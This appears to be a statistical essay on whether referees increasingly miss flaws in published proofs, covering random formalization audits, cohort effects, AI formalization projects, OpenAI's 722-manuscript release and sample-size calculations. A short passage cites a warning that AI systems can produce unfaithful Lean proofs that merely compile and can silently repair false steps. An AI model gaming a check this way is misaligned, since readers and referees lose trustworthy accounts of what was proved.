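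Rewriting a proof before formalizing it can also hide flaws. Hales divides formalizers into "scribes", who copy the original proof faithfully, and "revisionists", who overhaul it, and he calls himself a revisionist. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes substantial changes to the written part of the proof to suit Flyspeck, and the final version also divides space differently. Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors but do not claim to have verified the original proof. Under the coding rule, the theorem counts as checked but the published proof does not.

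### A random audit

The remedy is to choose the proofs at random. The researcher lists every paper that certain journals accepted in each cohort, draws a random sample from each list, and has people or AI agents formalize every sampled paper. Because the researcher sets the selection probabilities, the weights are exact, and nobody's doubts or tastes can affect which papers are in the sample. The researcher can sample some subjects more heavily, as long as every paper has a chance of being selected.

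The formalizers should formalize the version the journal accepted, as written. They should use the same tools and budget for every cohort, because otherwise a difference in flaws could reflect better software. The budget has to be fixed in advance, or people will be tempted to spend more on the papers they suspect. When the money runs out, the project counts as stalled, and the formalizers record the step they reached and what stopped them. Experts then examine a random sample of the stalled papers. The audit should publish every outcome, including the passes.

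Even an audit with many stalls would be a great improvement. If formalizers finished 160 of 200 sampled papers and found six flaws, the flawed share in the sample would be between 3% and 23%, whatever the reasons for the 40 stalls. With 300 self-selected proofs, the corresponding range was 0.12% to 97.12%. (Sampling error would widen both ends of the audit's range.)

An audit can also help interpret the formalizations that people choose for themselves. If the audit finds flaws in 2% of its proofs and formalization finds flaws in 4% of the proofs people chose, k is about 2. An analyst could use this value to correct other data from the same period, but would need a new audit if people's reasons for choosing proofs changed.

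The Annals dataset is a convenient list to sample from. It covers the 207 papers in the journal's volumes from 2020 to mid-2026, and its ratings for difficulty and subject would make it easy to draw papers from every group. The sample should come from all 207 papers, because the team selected the 50 with formalized statements largely for ease.

The list still has serious limitations. It excludes retractions, errata and corrigenda. If this exclusion removes retracted papers as well as retraction notices, an audit would have to restore the papers, since they are accepted proofs with known flaws. The list also covers only one top journal, whose referees may be unusually careful, and only about six years, so a comparison with proofs from the 1980s would need a new list.

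The dataset's public results cannot replace an audit either. By early October 2026, AI systems had proved 28 of the 36 theorems in the easiest group, all 11 in the next, and one of three in the third, for a total of 40. The submissions were voluntary, with different budgets and access to the papers. The results list only accepted proofs, so nobody can tell whether anyone seriously tried and failed to prove the other ten theorems.

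Recent projects give a rough idea of the cost:

| Project | Papers | Reported use | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanMarathon | 2 | $1,070 | $535 |
| Garg | 13 finished, about 5 in progress | $16,416 | $910 to $1,260 |
| Bai and colleagues | 20 | 2.2 billion tokens | About $80, at Garg's average price per token |

The dollar figures are what the tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, would have cost at list prices. Garg used a $200-a-month subscription, and one paper took about a week's allowance. The $80 is a guess, because Bai and colleagues used a different model and perhaps a different mix of cheap and expensive tokens. At these rates, the tokens for an audit of 200 papers would cost between $16,000 and $250,000.

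Human checking adds to the cost. Bai and colleagues had two experts compare each paper with its Lean version. Garg has so far relied mostly on AI for this comparison and calls human verification the expensive part.

The published costs are also subject to selection bias, because they come from papers that people thought they could formalize. Bai and colleagues chose 20 papers on closely related topics and first built a library for them from a textbook. A random sample from the Annals would include some of the 30 papers in the hardest group, where formalizing the definitions alone would be a major research project. The averages in the table are therefore probably too low for an audit, and a fixed budget based on them would leave many of the hardest papers unfinished.

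## Separating changes in experts from changes in checking

A random audit controls which proofs people formalize, but time can still affect comparisons between cohorts. Proofs get older, formalization gets easier, and the papers that journals accept may get better or worse. All three can change how often formalization exposes flaws, and we can't separate their effects using dates alone. Demographers and epidemiologists call this the age–period–cohort problem.

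### Why dates are not enough

Let A be the date of acceptance, t the lag and E the date of exposure, so that E = A + t. Suppose the hazard of exposure changes at a steady rate with each of them:

log h = μ + αt + βA + γE

The slope α describes how scrutiny grows with a proof's age. As a proof ages, more results come to depend on it, which gives people more reason to formalize it. The slope γ describes formalization capacity on a given date, including the available tools, people and computers. The proposal requires the slope β, which describes the quality of acceptance in a cohort.

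Now take any number δ, add it to α and β, and subtract it from γ:

(α + δ)t + (β + δ)A + (γ − δ)E = αt + βA + γE + δ(t + A − E)

Since E = A + t, the last bracket is zero and every predicted hazard stays the same. The data can determine α + γ and β + γ, but not the three slopes separately. These three explanations therefore fit any set of dates equally well:

| Explanation | α (lag) | β (acceptance) | γ (exposure date) |
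|---|---|---|---|
| Only capacity grows | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Capacity is constant, scrutiny grows with age, and newer cohorts are worse | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Capacity grows twice as fast, scrutiny falls with age, and newer cohorts are better | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

In all three rows, the 2026 hazard for a proof accepted in 2010 is exp(2.6), or about 13.5, times the hazard for a new proof in 2000. But the cohort effect doubles every seven years in the second row and halves every seven years in the third. Collecting more exposures would not help distinguish the three.

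An analyst can get a single answer by assuming that one slope is zero, but the answer then depends on that assumption. For example, an analyst who leaves out the exposure date sets γ to zero and so attributes the effect of growing capacity to newer cohorts.

This problem affects only linear trends. A sudden jump in capacity in 2025 would bend every cohort's hazard in that year, and the δ term is linear, so it can't create or remove a bend. Dates are therefore enough to identify the jump, but not a slow decline in refereeing over several decades, which is what the proposal is meant to detect.

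### Recording every formalization

The way out is to measure capacity directly, using a dated record of every formalization, including those that found nothing. The analyst then models the number of flaws found relative to the number of proofs formalized:

log(expected flaws found) = log(proofs formalized) + μ + αt + βA

Capacity now enters as a known number, so there is no γ to estimate and no δ to move around.

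Suppose that in 2022 people formalized 50 proofs from 2000 and 50 from 2020, and found one and two flawed, respectively. In 2026 they formalize 1,000 from each cohort and find 20 and 40 flawed. Exposures have risen twentyfold, but the flawed share is still 2% in the older cohort and 4% in the newer one, so the rise came entirely from checking more proofs. Nobody could work this out from a list of the 63 exposed flaws, because it would omit the 2,037 proofs that passed.

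The method assumes that formalization stays equally sensitive to flaws over time. If AI systems silently repair more false steps each year, so that sensitivity falls by 5% a year, each cohort will seem to have about 5% fewer flaws than the one before. Planting known flaws in proofs every year would reveal the decline in sensitivity.

Readers cause a different bias, because they have had longer to correct older papers. Suppose each of two cohorts of 1,000 proofs had 50 flawed proofs at acceptance, and readers report flaws at a constant hazard of 0.03 a year. Formalizers check all the proofs in 2026, but they use corrected versions where available.

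| Year of acceptance | Flawed at acceptance | Reported by readers before 2026 | Left for formalizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 2016 | 50 | 13 | 37 |

If a researcher counts only the flaws that formalizers found, the newer cohort appears to have about 2.5 times as many as the older one. Adding the flaws that readers reported brings the total to 50 in each cohort. If the reports are dated, the researcher can also see that readers found 13 flaws in each cohort within ten years of acceptance, so they were equally quick in both.

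Dated errata are especially important when all the formalizations happen in one year. A proof's acceptance date then determines its age, so the formalizations can't separate the effect of age from the effect of cohort.

However, many corrections never appear in print. If formalizers had learned half of the readers' corrections informally from experts and used them without reporting them, the totals would be about 33 and 44, and the newer cohort would wrongly look a third worse. Others appear very late. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022) mentions a mathematician who withdrew a preprint 24 years after submitting it. An equally slow correction to a 2016 paper would not appear until 2040.

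### How fast capacity grew

The capacity to formalize proofs has grown greatly in recent years. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes several days or weeks, even when the computer already has all the necessary definitions. At one week per page, the 15,000 pages behind the classification of finite simple groups would take one person about 300 years. That estimate is probably too low, because research papers are harder to formalize than textbooks. Axiom's agents took 24 days, although they may not have translated every page.

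Fermat's Last Theorem offers a similar contrast. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard holds a five-year grant to formalize the theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its model Claude formalized it in 11 days, largely autonomously. That figure slightly understates the work, since several earlier attempts supplied about 7% of the final code, not counting boilerplate, according to TechRadar.

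| Project | Time | Size | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Tensor Experiment, 2020–2022 | 19 months | One theorem | About 15 people contributed |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | 11 days | 13 million lines | Gave occasional high-level guidance |
| Quotient-closed subcategories, August 2026 | 8 days, then 3 days of completion | One paper of about 60 pages | The author gave the model instructions |
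| Classification of finite simple groups, October 2026 | 24 days | 43.1 million lines | Staff directed dozens of agents |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took even less time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model spent about 88 hours finding the proof and 17 hours formalizing and verifying it.

Lines of code are a poor measure of capacity. Anthropic puts the Fermat proof at 10.5 million lines, excluding generated boilerplate. Axiom's agents wrote about 2,900 lines per source page for the classification but about 2,100 for the Stacks Project. Autonomy is also hard to measure, though it seems to be increasing. Mehta reports that, according to Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom, the company imposed only a partial hierarchy for the Stacks Project and the agents found tasks for themselves.

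These are also showcase projects, run by companies with far more computing power than most mathematicians have. Buzzard writes on Xena that his own machine quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat code. He succeeded only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The paper on quotient-closed subcategories is a better guide to what an individual author can do. But for the calculation we need to know how many papers are formalized each year, and we can't learn that from a few showcase projects.

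### A burst of long and short lags

When formalization capacity jumps, formalizers start working through decades of unchecked papers, so the first flaws they expose have long lags. They also begin to check new papers soon after acceptance, and the flaws they find in those papers have short lags. The average lag depends on how much of the backlog is left.

Suppose journals have accepted 1,000 proofs a year since the start of 1976, of which 2% are flawed, and nobody formalized any of them before 2026. From then on, the checking intensity is 0.5 a year for every proof, old or new. Ignoring discoveries by readers, the expected results are:

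| Year of exposure | Flaws from the backlog | Their mean lag (years) | Flaws from proofs accepted since 2026 | Their mean lag (years) | Overall mean lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 393 | 25.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 25.2 |
| 2030 | 53 | 29.5 | 18 | 1.5 | 22.4 |
| 2035 | 4 | 34.5 | 20 | 1.9 | 7.8 |

The flawed share is 2% in every cohort, and experts read proofs as well in 2035 as in 1976. But someone who followed the proposal would be alarmed in 2026, when lags of several decades suddenly appear, and reassured by 2035.

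The recorded cases look like the beginning of this pattern. Roby's and Walter's papers, with lags of 59 and 40 years, came from the backlog. The short lags should come from new papers, but many authors now formalize their new papers, especially those written with AI, before any journal has accepted them.

### Checking before acceptance

Haruhisa Enomoto's paper *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* shows how a flaw can disappear before there is a lag to measure. The paper concerns algebras whose modules, which generalize vector spaces, are all built from finitely many basic ones. The conjecture is that, for every number i, the number of collections with i basic modules that are closed under taking quotients equals the number that are closed under taking submodules. Enomoto proves this in several cases.

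Claude Fable 5 proposed the conjecture on July 6, 2026, and the AI systems supplied essential parts of most of the proofs. Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also reviewed the manuscript repeatedly. On August 1, formalization revealed gaps in the arguments for i = 3 and i = 4 that several AI reviews had missed. GPT-5.6 Sol then repaired both the proofs and the Lean code.

The gaps were at most 26 days old and had been repaired before Enomoto finished the paper on August 21. No journal had accepted the paper, so there is no lag between acceptance and exposure to measure. If he had submitted the July version and a journal had accepted it, the same gaps might have been recorded years later as flaws that experts had missed.

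The case is weak evidence about how well anyone reads proofs. Fable 5 had written the original proof for i = 3, so its reviews were not independent. Enomoto began reading the AI-generated proofs in detail only around July 30, so he had barely any time to find the gaps himself.

The case also shows why the date when code first compiles can be misleading. By August 7, the model had formalized almost the entire paper. Two days later, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on extra hypotheses. The formalization was complete only on August 10, which is the date a record of formalizations should use.

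AI companies have also started to formalize their own results. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the solutions, people prepared manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument.

Formalizing a proof faithfully before experts accept it removes it from the population at risk, because the author can fix any flaw before submission, so later formalization has nothing to expose. The remaining proofs are not a random sample, since authors will formalize the easy ones first.

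Suppose journals accept 1,000 proofs. Of these, 600 are in fields with good Lean libraries, where 30 are flawed and formalization exposes the flaws after two years on average. The other 400 are in fields with poor libraries, where 70 are flawed and the average lag is 20 years. If formalizers eventually check all 1,000 proofs, the mean lag is (30 × 2 + 70 × 20)/100 = 14.6 years.

Suppose that authors in the first group formalize their proofs before submission and repair all 30 flaws. The flawed share of accepted proofs falls from 10% to 7%. Among the 400 proofs still at risk of containing a flaw, 17.5% are flawed, compared with 10% of the original 1,000. The mean lag rises from 14.6 years to 20 because authors were more careful, not because experts missed more flaws.

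A study should therefore record whether formalization happened before or after acceptance. Proofs checked before acceptance should count towards capacity but stay out of the risk set, provided the Lean proof follows the written one. They should still be listed as accepted papers when cohorts are compared. Otherwise, the newer cohorts will increasingly consist of papers that were too hard to formalize.

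### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Some of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October 2026 release came with Lean code and others did not. Buzzard says around 45% had code, but later in the same post he counts 290 papers, which is 40%. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives 42%, but this is a percentage of the main results, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families. About 38 of Buzzard's 290 papers have code that does not state the main theorem. Without them, about 252 remain, or 35% of the 722.

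OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, a day after the release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said that its internal audit had found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

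None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the code made a difference. About 60% of the manuscripts had none, so three unrelated errors landing at random would all fall in manuscripts without code 21% of the time. The case for formalization rests instead on what Lean checks.

A better reason to worry about the papers without code is that OpenAI may have tried to formalize some of them and failed because the proofs were wrong. Suppose 36 of the 722 papers, or 5%, are flawed, and none of these is among the 290 with Lean code. Then 36 of the remaining 432, or 8.3%, are flawed. OpenAI promises in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formalizations as it obtains them. If it adds 200 for sound papers, the flawed share of the papers still without code will rise to 15.5%, even though the proofs haven't changed.

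The repository could supply the dated records that most of the literature lacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that corrections will appear as new versions and earlier versions will stay public, so a coder could date and grade each of the 14 revisions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 103 of the 372 families and marks those that had Lean code on October 7. Comparing this list with later versions of the repository would show which papers OpenAI formalized afterwards, and when.

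The failures are missing, however. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked the company to publish the ones the model could not solve. If the failures included drafts that looked convincing until somebody found a mistake, they would help show how many flawed proofs OpenAI's own checks stopped.

### How experts decide to accept an AI proof

Acceptance is harder to date for these papers than for ordinary ones, because few experts have examined them in detail. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a formal verification. He expects acceptance to take time. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming.

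Readability also affects which papers get a careful reading. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Rejecting a paper for this reason keeps its flaws out of the accepted literature even if no one noticed them.

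A favorable first impression isn't acceptance. Scientific American reported that in the first round of First Proof, an experiment that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, experts were questioning some apparently credible solutions almost as soon as the organizers revealed the answers. Dating acceptance from the first positive comments would have produced spurious lags of a few hours or days.

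Some experts give Lean a large role in the decision. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts with verified proofs. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and worries mainly about those without Lean verification, which are more than half.

The clearest example of how experts use formalization is OpenAI's October 26 claim to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. According to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, they said that before releasing it they "would like to be convinced that it is correct". They have since released it with several assessments. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post that is very critical of OpenAI, describes the assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material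 as mainly checks that the Lean code matches the claims stated in words. The post also disputes OpenAI's suggestion that the result solves half of the Millennium Prize problem. Lean can't settle that dispute, which is about what the theorem means, not whether its proof is valid.

Experts miss a flaw in an ordinary paper by failing to see it in the written argument. If journals begin to accept AI proofs because the Lean code compiles, experts could also miss a flaw by failing to notice that the code proves a different statement from the paper's or follows a different argument. The expert miss rate would then include both kinds of error, and comparing the two kinds of paper as if referees had read them in the same way would confuse a change in the experts' task with a change in their skill.

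### Seven weeks of follow-up

On November 29, 2026, 54 days after the release, Infobae still reported three withdrawn manuscripts. It added that OpenAI had corrected others whose flaws invalidated their conclusions, so the withdrawals don't account for all the serious errors found.

Little else has had time to happen. Suppose again that 36 of the papers without Lean code are flawed, and that their checking intensity is a very high 0.5 a year. Formalization would then expose only two or three of them in 54 days, on average. Buzzard also wrote in November that, for many of the papers with Lean code, nobody had yet done all the tests needed to interpret it, though he had no reason to think the tests would fail.

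Even those two or three exposures would have no lag under the coding rule unless a journal had already accepted the papers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results usually need months or years of review. The lag has therefore probably not started for most of these manuscripts.

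## How many exposed flaws a trend requires

Two or three exposed flaws can't reveal a trend, even with accurate dates. The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of flaws formalization has exposed, and much less on the number of proofs checked. A count of D independent flaws has a standard error of about √D, so its relative error is about 1/√D, which is 50% for 4 flaws, 20% for 25 and 10% for 100.

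If formalizers find flaws in 20 of 1,000 proofs, the flawed share is 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 3.1%. If they find flaws in 20 of 10,000, the share is 0.2%, with an interval from 0.12% to 0.31%. The upper limit is about 2.5 times the lower one in both cases, even though the second sample is ten times as large.

A study also has to fix its error rates in advance. All calculations here use a two-sided test at the 5% level, which falsely indicates a change 5% of the time when there is none. They also use 80% power, so the test detects a change of the assumed size 80% of the time. The corresponding normal quantiles are z_α/2 = 1.96 and z_β = 0.84, so (z_α/2 + z_β)² is about 7.85.

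### Schoenfeld's formula

The log-rank test is the standard way to check whether two survival curves differ. It compares the number of exposures in one cohort with the number expected if both cohorts had the same hazard. In 1983 David Schoenfeld published a formula for the number of events the test needs:

D = (z_α/2 + z_β)² / [p(1 − p)(log HR)²]

HR is the hazard ratio to be detected, and p is the share of at-risk proofs in the first cohort. If the hazards are equal, each exposure falls in that cohort with probability p, and this outcome has a variance of p(1 − p). After D exposures, the estimate of log HR has a standard error of about 1/√(D · p(1 − p)). For 80% power, the true log HR must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero, and solving for D gives the formula.

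| Hazard ratio | Exposures needed, equal cohorts | Exposures needed, 10% of proofs in one cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 191 | 531 |
| 2 | 66 | 182 |
| 3 | 27 | 73 |

CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations* gives the same formula but describes p as the event rate in the population. An analyst who followed that description and entered 2% would conclude that detecting a doubled hazard takes 834 exposures instead of 66.

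Follow-up length, censoring and the shape of the baseline hazard don't appear in the formula. As Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* explains, they affect only how many subjects a study needs, and how long it takes, to reach the required number of events. *Log-Rank Test Sample Size Calculator* converts events to subjects by dividing the number of events needed by the probability of an event. In its example, 35% of patients have the event and 10% drop out, so 247 events require 785 patients.

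Exposed flaws are much harder to collect for proofs. In the earlier example of two cohorts with flawed shares of 2% and 4%, formalization exposed flaws in an average of 1.2% of accepted proofs within ten years. Collecting 66 exposures at that rate would take about 5,600 accepted proofs, of which people would formalize about 2,200.

The requirement of 66 is also slightly too low. *Asymptotic validity of Schoenfeld’s sample size formula* (2026) points out that the classical derivation assumes equal hazards when calculating the information in the data. If one hazard is twice the other, about two thirds of the exposures fall in one cohort. Replacing p(1 − p) = 1/4 with 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 raises the requirement to 74.

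The log-rank test detects a difference in the exposure hazard. This difference reflects a difference in experts only if both cohorts have the same checking intensity, sensitivity, flawed share of submissions and acceptance rate of sound proofs.

The formula doesn't apply to a right-truncated list of lags. Such a list is far less informative because most of the information is in the share of accepted proofs whose flaws are exposed, which can't be calculated from the lags alone. If two cohorts have the same share of flawed proofs, ten years of follow-up, and true mean lags of 20 and 40 years, formalization exposes 39% of the flaws in the first and 22% in the second. Someone who tracked every accepted proof could detect this difference with about 100 exposures in total. But the mean lags on the list would be 4.6 and 4.8 years, and detecting that difference would take about 3,000 flaws from each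 cohort.

### Sample sizes for the flawed share

The flawed share is a better target because it doesn't depend on how fast people formalize proofs. To detect a difference between shares π₁ and π₂, a study needs this many formalized proofs from each cohort:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · [π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂)] / (π₂ − π₁)²

For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384)/0.0004, or about 1,139 proofs per cohort. The two cohorts together would yield about 68 flaws, almost as many as Schoenfeld's formula requires for a doubled hazard. A smaller rise, from 2% to 3%, requires 3,823 proofs per cohort, which would yield about 191 flaws in total.

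An audit with 100 proofs from each of two cohorts could therefore detect only a very large change. If 2% of the older proofs were flawed, about 12% of the newer ones would have to be flawed for the audit to detect the difference. The audit would still be worth doing, because a rough estimate of the flawed share is much better than none, but it is unlikely to settle whether the share is rising. At the token costs of earlier projects, formalizing 2,278 proofs would cost between about $180,000 and $2.9 million, not counting any human checking.

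### A steady rise over several cohorts

The proposal concerns a gradual change, so it is more natural to compare several yearly cohorts than two. Let x be the number of years since the first cohort, and suppose formalizers check the same number of proofs from each cohort. As in the earlier model of flaws found relative to proofs formalized, let the flawed share change by a constant factor exp(β) each year.

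The slope β is easier to estimate when there are more flaws and when the years are further apart. Its standard error is about 1/√(D · Var(x)), where Var(x) is the variance of the years. The true slope again has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero, so

D ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)² / [β² Var(x)]

Schoenfeld's formula is the special case of this with two cohorts, where x is 0 or 1 and its variance is p(1 − p). For predictors with more than two values, such as a year, the CBU statistics Wiki refers readers to formulas that Hsieh and Lavori published in 2000.

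With five yearly cohorts, x runs from 0 to 4 and has a variance of 2. A rise of 20% a year means β = log 1.2 = 0.182, so D is 7.85/(0.0332 × 2), or about 119 flaws. If the average flawed share is 2%, finding them takes about 5,950 formalized proofs, or 1,190 from each year. The flawed share would rise from 1.3% in the first cohort to 2.8% in the last.

| Flawed share | Proofs per cohort to detect a doubling | Flaws found | Proofs in total to detect a 20% yearly rise | Flaws found |
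|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,316 | 69 | 11,900 | 119 |
| 2% | 1,139 | 68 | 5,950 | 119 |
| 5% | 432 | 65 | 2,380 | 119 |

The first column gives the older cohort's share for a doubling and the five-year average share for a yearly rise. The number of flaws required hardly changes from row to row, but the number of proofs required is inversely proportional to how common flaws are.

The study could use fewer proofs by taking all of them from the first and last years. The variance of x would then be 4, and 60 flaws would be enough to detect the same slope. But nobody could then tell a steady rise from a sudden jump in the third year.

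Covering a longer period helps much more than checking more proofs per year. Detecting a rise of 5% a year would take about 1,650 flaws over five yearly cohorts but only about 100 over twenty. If refereeing has been getting slowly worse for decades, old papers are therefore the best place to look for the trend, provided the study also counts flaws that readers have already reported.

### Clustering, weights and missed flaws

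These sample sizes are valid only if flaws are independent, but flaws tend to occur together. A careless author may make several mistakes in one paper. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of the same sign error, so they count as only one mistake.

Survey statisticians measure the effect of such clusters with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the required sample. For clusters of m results with a correlation of ρ between them, it is

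1 + (m − 1)ρ

If a study checks five results per paper and the correlation between results in the same paper is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Detecting a doubling then requires about 123 flaws instead of 68. A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. If 2% of results are flawed overall, it means that when one result in a paper is flawed, each of the others has about a 22% chance of being flawed too.

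Clusters of unequal size increase the number of flaws required. If half of the papers have one result each and the other half have nine, the average is still five, but most results are in the papers with nine. The design effect rises to 2.44, and the study needs about 167 flaws.

The coding rule requires one record per paper, which removes clustering within papers but not clustering by author or shared lemma. Mehta compares the Stacks Project to a family tree because so many of its results trace back to earlier ones. If an early lemma were false, hundreds of later proofs might fail. An analyst should count a false lemma once, or calculate standard errors from whole clusters instead of single proofs.

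Clusters that span both cohorts affect the comparison less. If the same authors write equal numbers of papers in each cohort, their habits affect the share of flawed papers equally in both, so the effects largely cancel out. A study could therefore compare older and newer papers by the same people, though the result would apply only to authors with long careers.

Unequal weights also reduce precision. In the earlier example with famous and ordinary proofs, 100 formalized proofs had a weight of 2 and 196 had a weight of 50. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

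(100 × 2 + 196 × 50)² / (100 × 2² + 196 × 50²) = 204

The 296 formalized proofs are therefore worth about 204 equally weighted ones, a loss equivalent to a design effect of 1.45.

If formalization reveals only 90% of flaws in both cohorts, the study still needs about 68 exposed flaws, but it has to check about 11% more proofs to find them. False alarms increase the number of proofs needed by more than missed flaws do. If, as well as missing 10% of flaws, formalization flagged 1% of sound proofs and nobody traced those flags back to the paper, the study would need about 1,750 proofs per cohort instead of 1,139.

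| Assumptions | Flaws to find | Proofs per cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Independent flaws, equal weights, perfect detection | 68 | 1,139 |
| With a design effect of 1.8 for clustering | 123 | 2,050 |
| With a further factor of 1.45 for weights | 178 | 2,970 |
| With 90% sensitivity as well | 178 | 3,300 |

Multiplying the factors is only an approximation, but it shows that a realistic study could easily need three times as many proofs as the basic formula gives.

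Only formalizations that follow the written proof count towards the 3,300. Bastounis and colleagues warn about another kind, in which an AI system succeeds by producing any proof that Lean accepts. If 40% of the available formalizations were of that kind, a study would have to collect 5,500 per cohort to get 3,300 that count.

### When a cohort has no flaws

Formalizers may check a whole cohort and find nothing. The flawed share is then probably small but not necessarily zero. If the true share is π, the probability of finding no flaws in n independent proofs is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

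π ≈ 3/n

because −log(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If formalizers check 300 proofs and find no flaws, the 95% upper bound on the flawed share is 1%. To rule out a share of 2%, they would need about 150 clean proofs.

The bound rises if some flaws go undetected. With a sensitivity of 60% it is 5/n, so 300 clean proofs would rule out only shares above 1.7%. Clustering also raises the bound. With a design effect of 1.8, the 300 proofs are equivalent to about 167 independent ones, so the bound is 1.8% even with perfect detection.

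The rule is easy to misuse. Applying it to the 29,500 theorems in the final proof from Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem would give a flawed share of at most 0.01%. That figure would be far too reassuring, because there is no evidence that anyone compared all the formal arguments with the published ones.

A cohort with no flaws is also hard to tell apart from one with a few. Suppose formalizers check equal numbers of proofs from two periods and find five flaws, all in the newer one. If both periods are equally prone to flaws, the probability that all five fall in the same period is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is not significant at the 5% level. With six flaws it is 3.1%. The earlier table has only five dated flaws exposed by formalization, so they can't show a significant difference between two equal groups, however they are divided.

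### What 34 deviations could reveal

Axiom's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups has produced the largest count of problems so far. Suppose all 34 of the noteworthy deviations that Axiom reports are independent flaws in different works, and half of the works checked come from an earlier period and half from a later one. Rearranging Schoenfeld's formula gives the smallest detectable ratio between the two flawed shares:

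log HR = 2.80 / √(34 × 1/4) = 0.96

The ratio is exp(0.96), or about 2.6. If the flawed share had merely doubled, the analysis would probably miss it.

| Flaws | Smallest ratio detectable with equal periods |
|---|---|
| 17 | 3.9 |
| 34 | 2.6 |
| 68 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 1.5 |

Even 2.6 is a little too low, because the formula relies on a normal approximation. An exact test at the 5% level needs a split of at least 24 to 10, since a split at least as uneven as 23 to 11 would occur by chance 5.8% of the time. To get a split of 24 to 10 or more about 80% of the time, the true ratio has to be about 3.

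The periods may also be unequal, and if only a tenth of the works came from the later one, the formula would give a detectable ratio of about 5. Clustering by author also raises the ratio. About 100 mathematicians wrote the more than 500 articles, or roughly five each if we ignore joint papers. If papers by the same author had a correlation of 0.2, the 34 flaws would provide only as much information as about 19 independent ones, and the detectable ratio for equal periods would rise from 2.6 to 3.6.

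The count of 34 could rise or fall once someone applies the coding rule to Axiom's errata, and Axiom's announcement doesn't break it down by period. The project's website could supply some of the missing data. There, Cureton and colleagues show each of the 139 works in the agents' initial plan as a block sized by how many statements it supplies, next to a scale of years from 1870 to 2026. A researcher with the errata could count works and statements by period, then repeat the calculation with the number of confirmed flaws.

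Describing these particular papers requires no statistical test, but drawing a conclusion about how carefully experts were reading requires checking whether a difference between the periods is too large to be chance.

### Estimates from a handful of flaws

Cox and logistic regression, the usual methods, also give biased answers when few flaws have been exposed. The estimated effects tend to be too large and are sometimes infinite. Both methods use the coefficients that make the observed data most probable, which works well when there are many exposed flaws.

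Suppose two equal cohorts have ten exposures between them, and the true hazard is twice as high in the newer one. The Cox estimate of the hazard ratio is the number of exposures in the newer cohort divided by the number in the older one. In 1.7% of samples, all ten exposures are in the newer cohort and the estimate is infinite. In the others, the average estimate, calculated on the log scale, is 2.11 instead of 2. The bias is usually greater in models with more coefficients. A common rule of thumb is therefore to have at least ten events per coefficient, so 34 flaws would support about three coefficients. Adjusting for year, field, length, fame and age would require about 50 flaws.

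David Firth published a correction in 1993. It adds a penalty to the log-likelihood:

ℓ*(β) = ℓ(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

Here ℓ is the ordinary log-likelihood and |I(β)| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The information shrinks towards zero as a coefficient becomes extreme, so the penalty pulls the estimate back to a finite value. In the example, the penalty has the same effect as adding half an exposure to each cohort. The average estimate becomes 2.01, and every sample gives a finite estimate.

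Firth's correction reduces bias in the estimate but doesn't add any information. Suppose formalizers find no flaws in 300 older proofs and five in 300 newer ones. Ordinary logistic regression gives an infinite odds ratio, while Firth's method gives (5.5/295.5)/(0.5/300.5), or about 11. Although that estimate is large, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to infinity, so the data are still compatible with no change.

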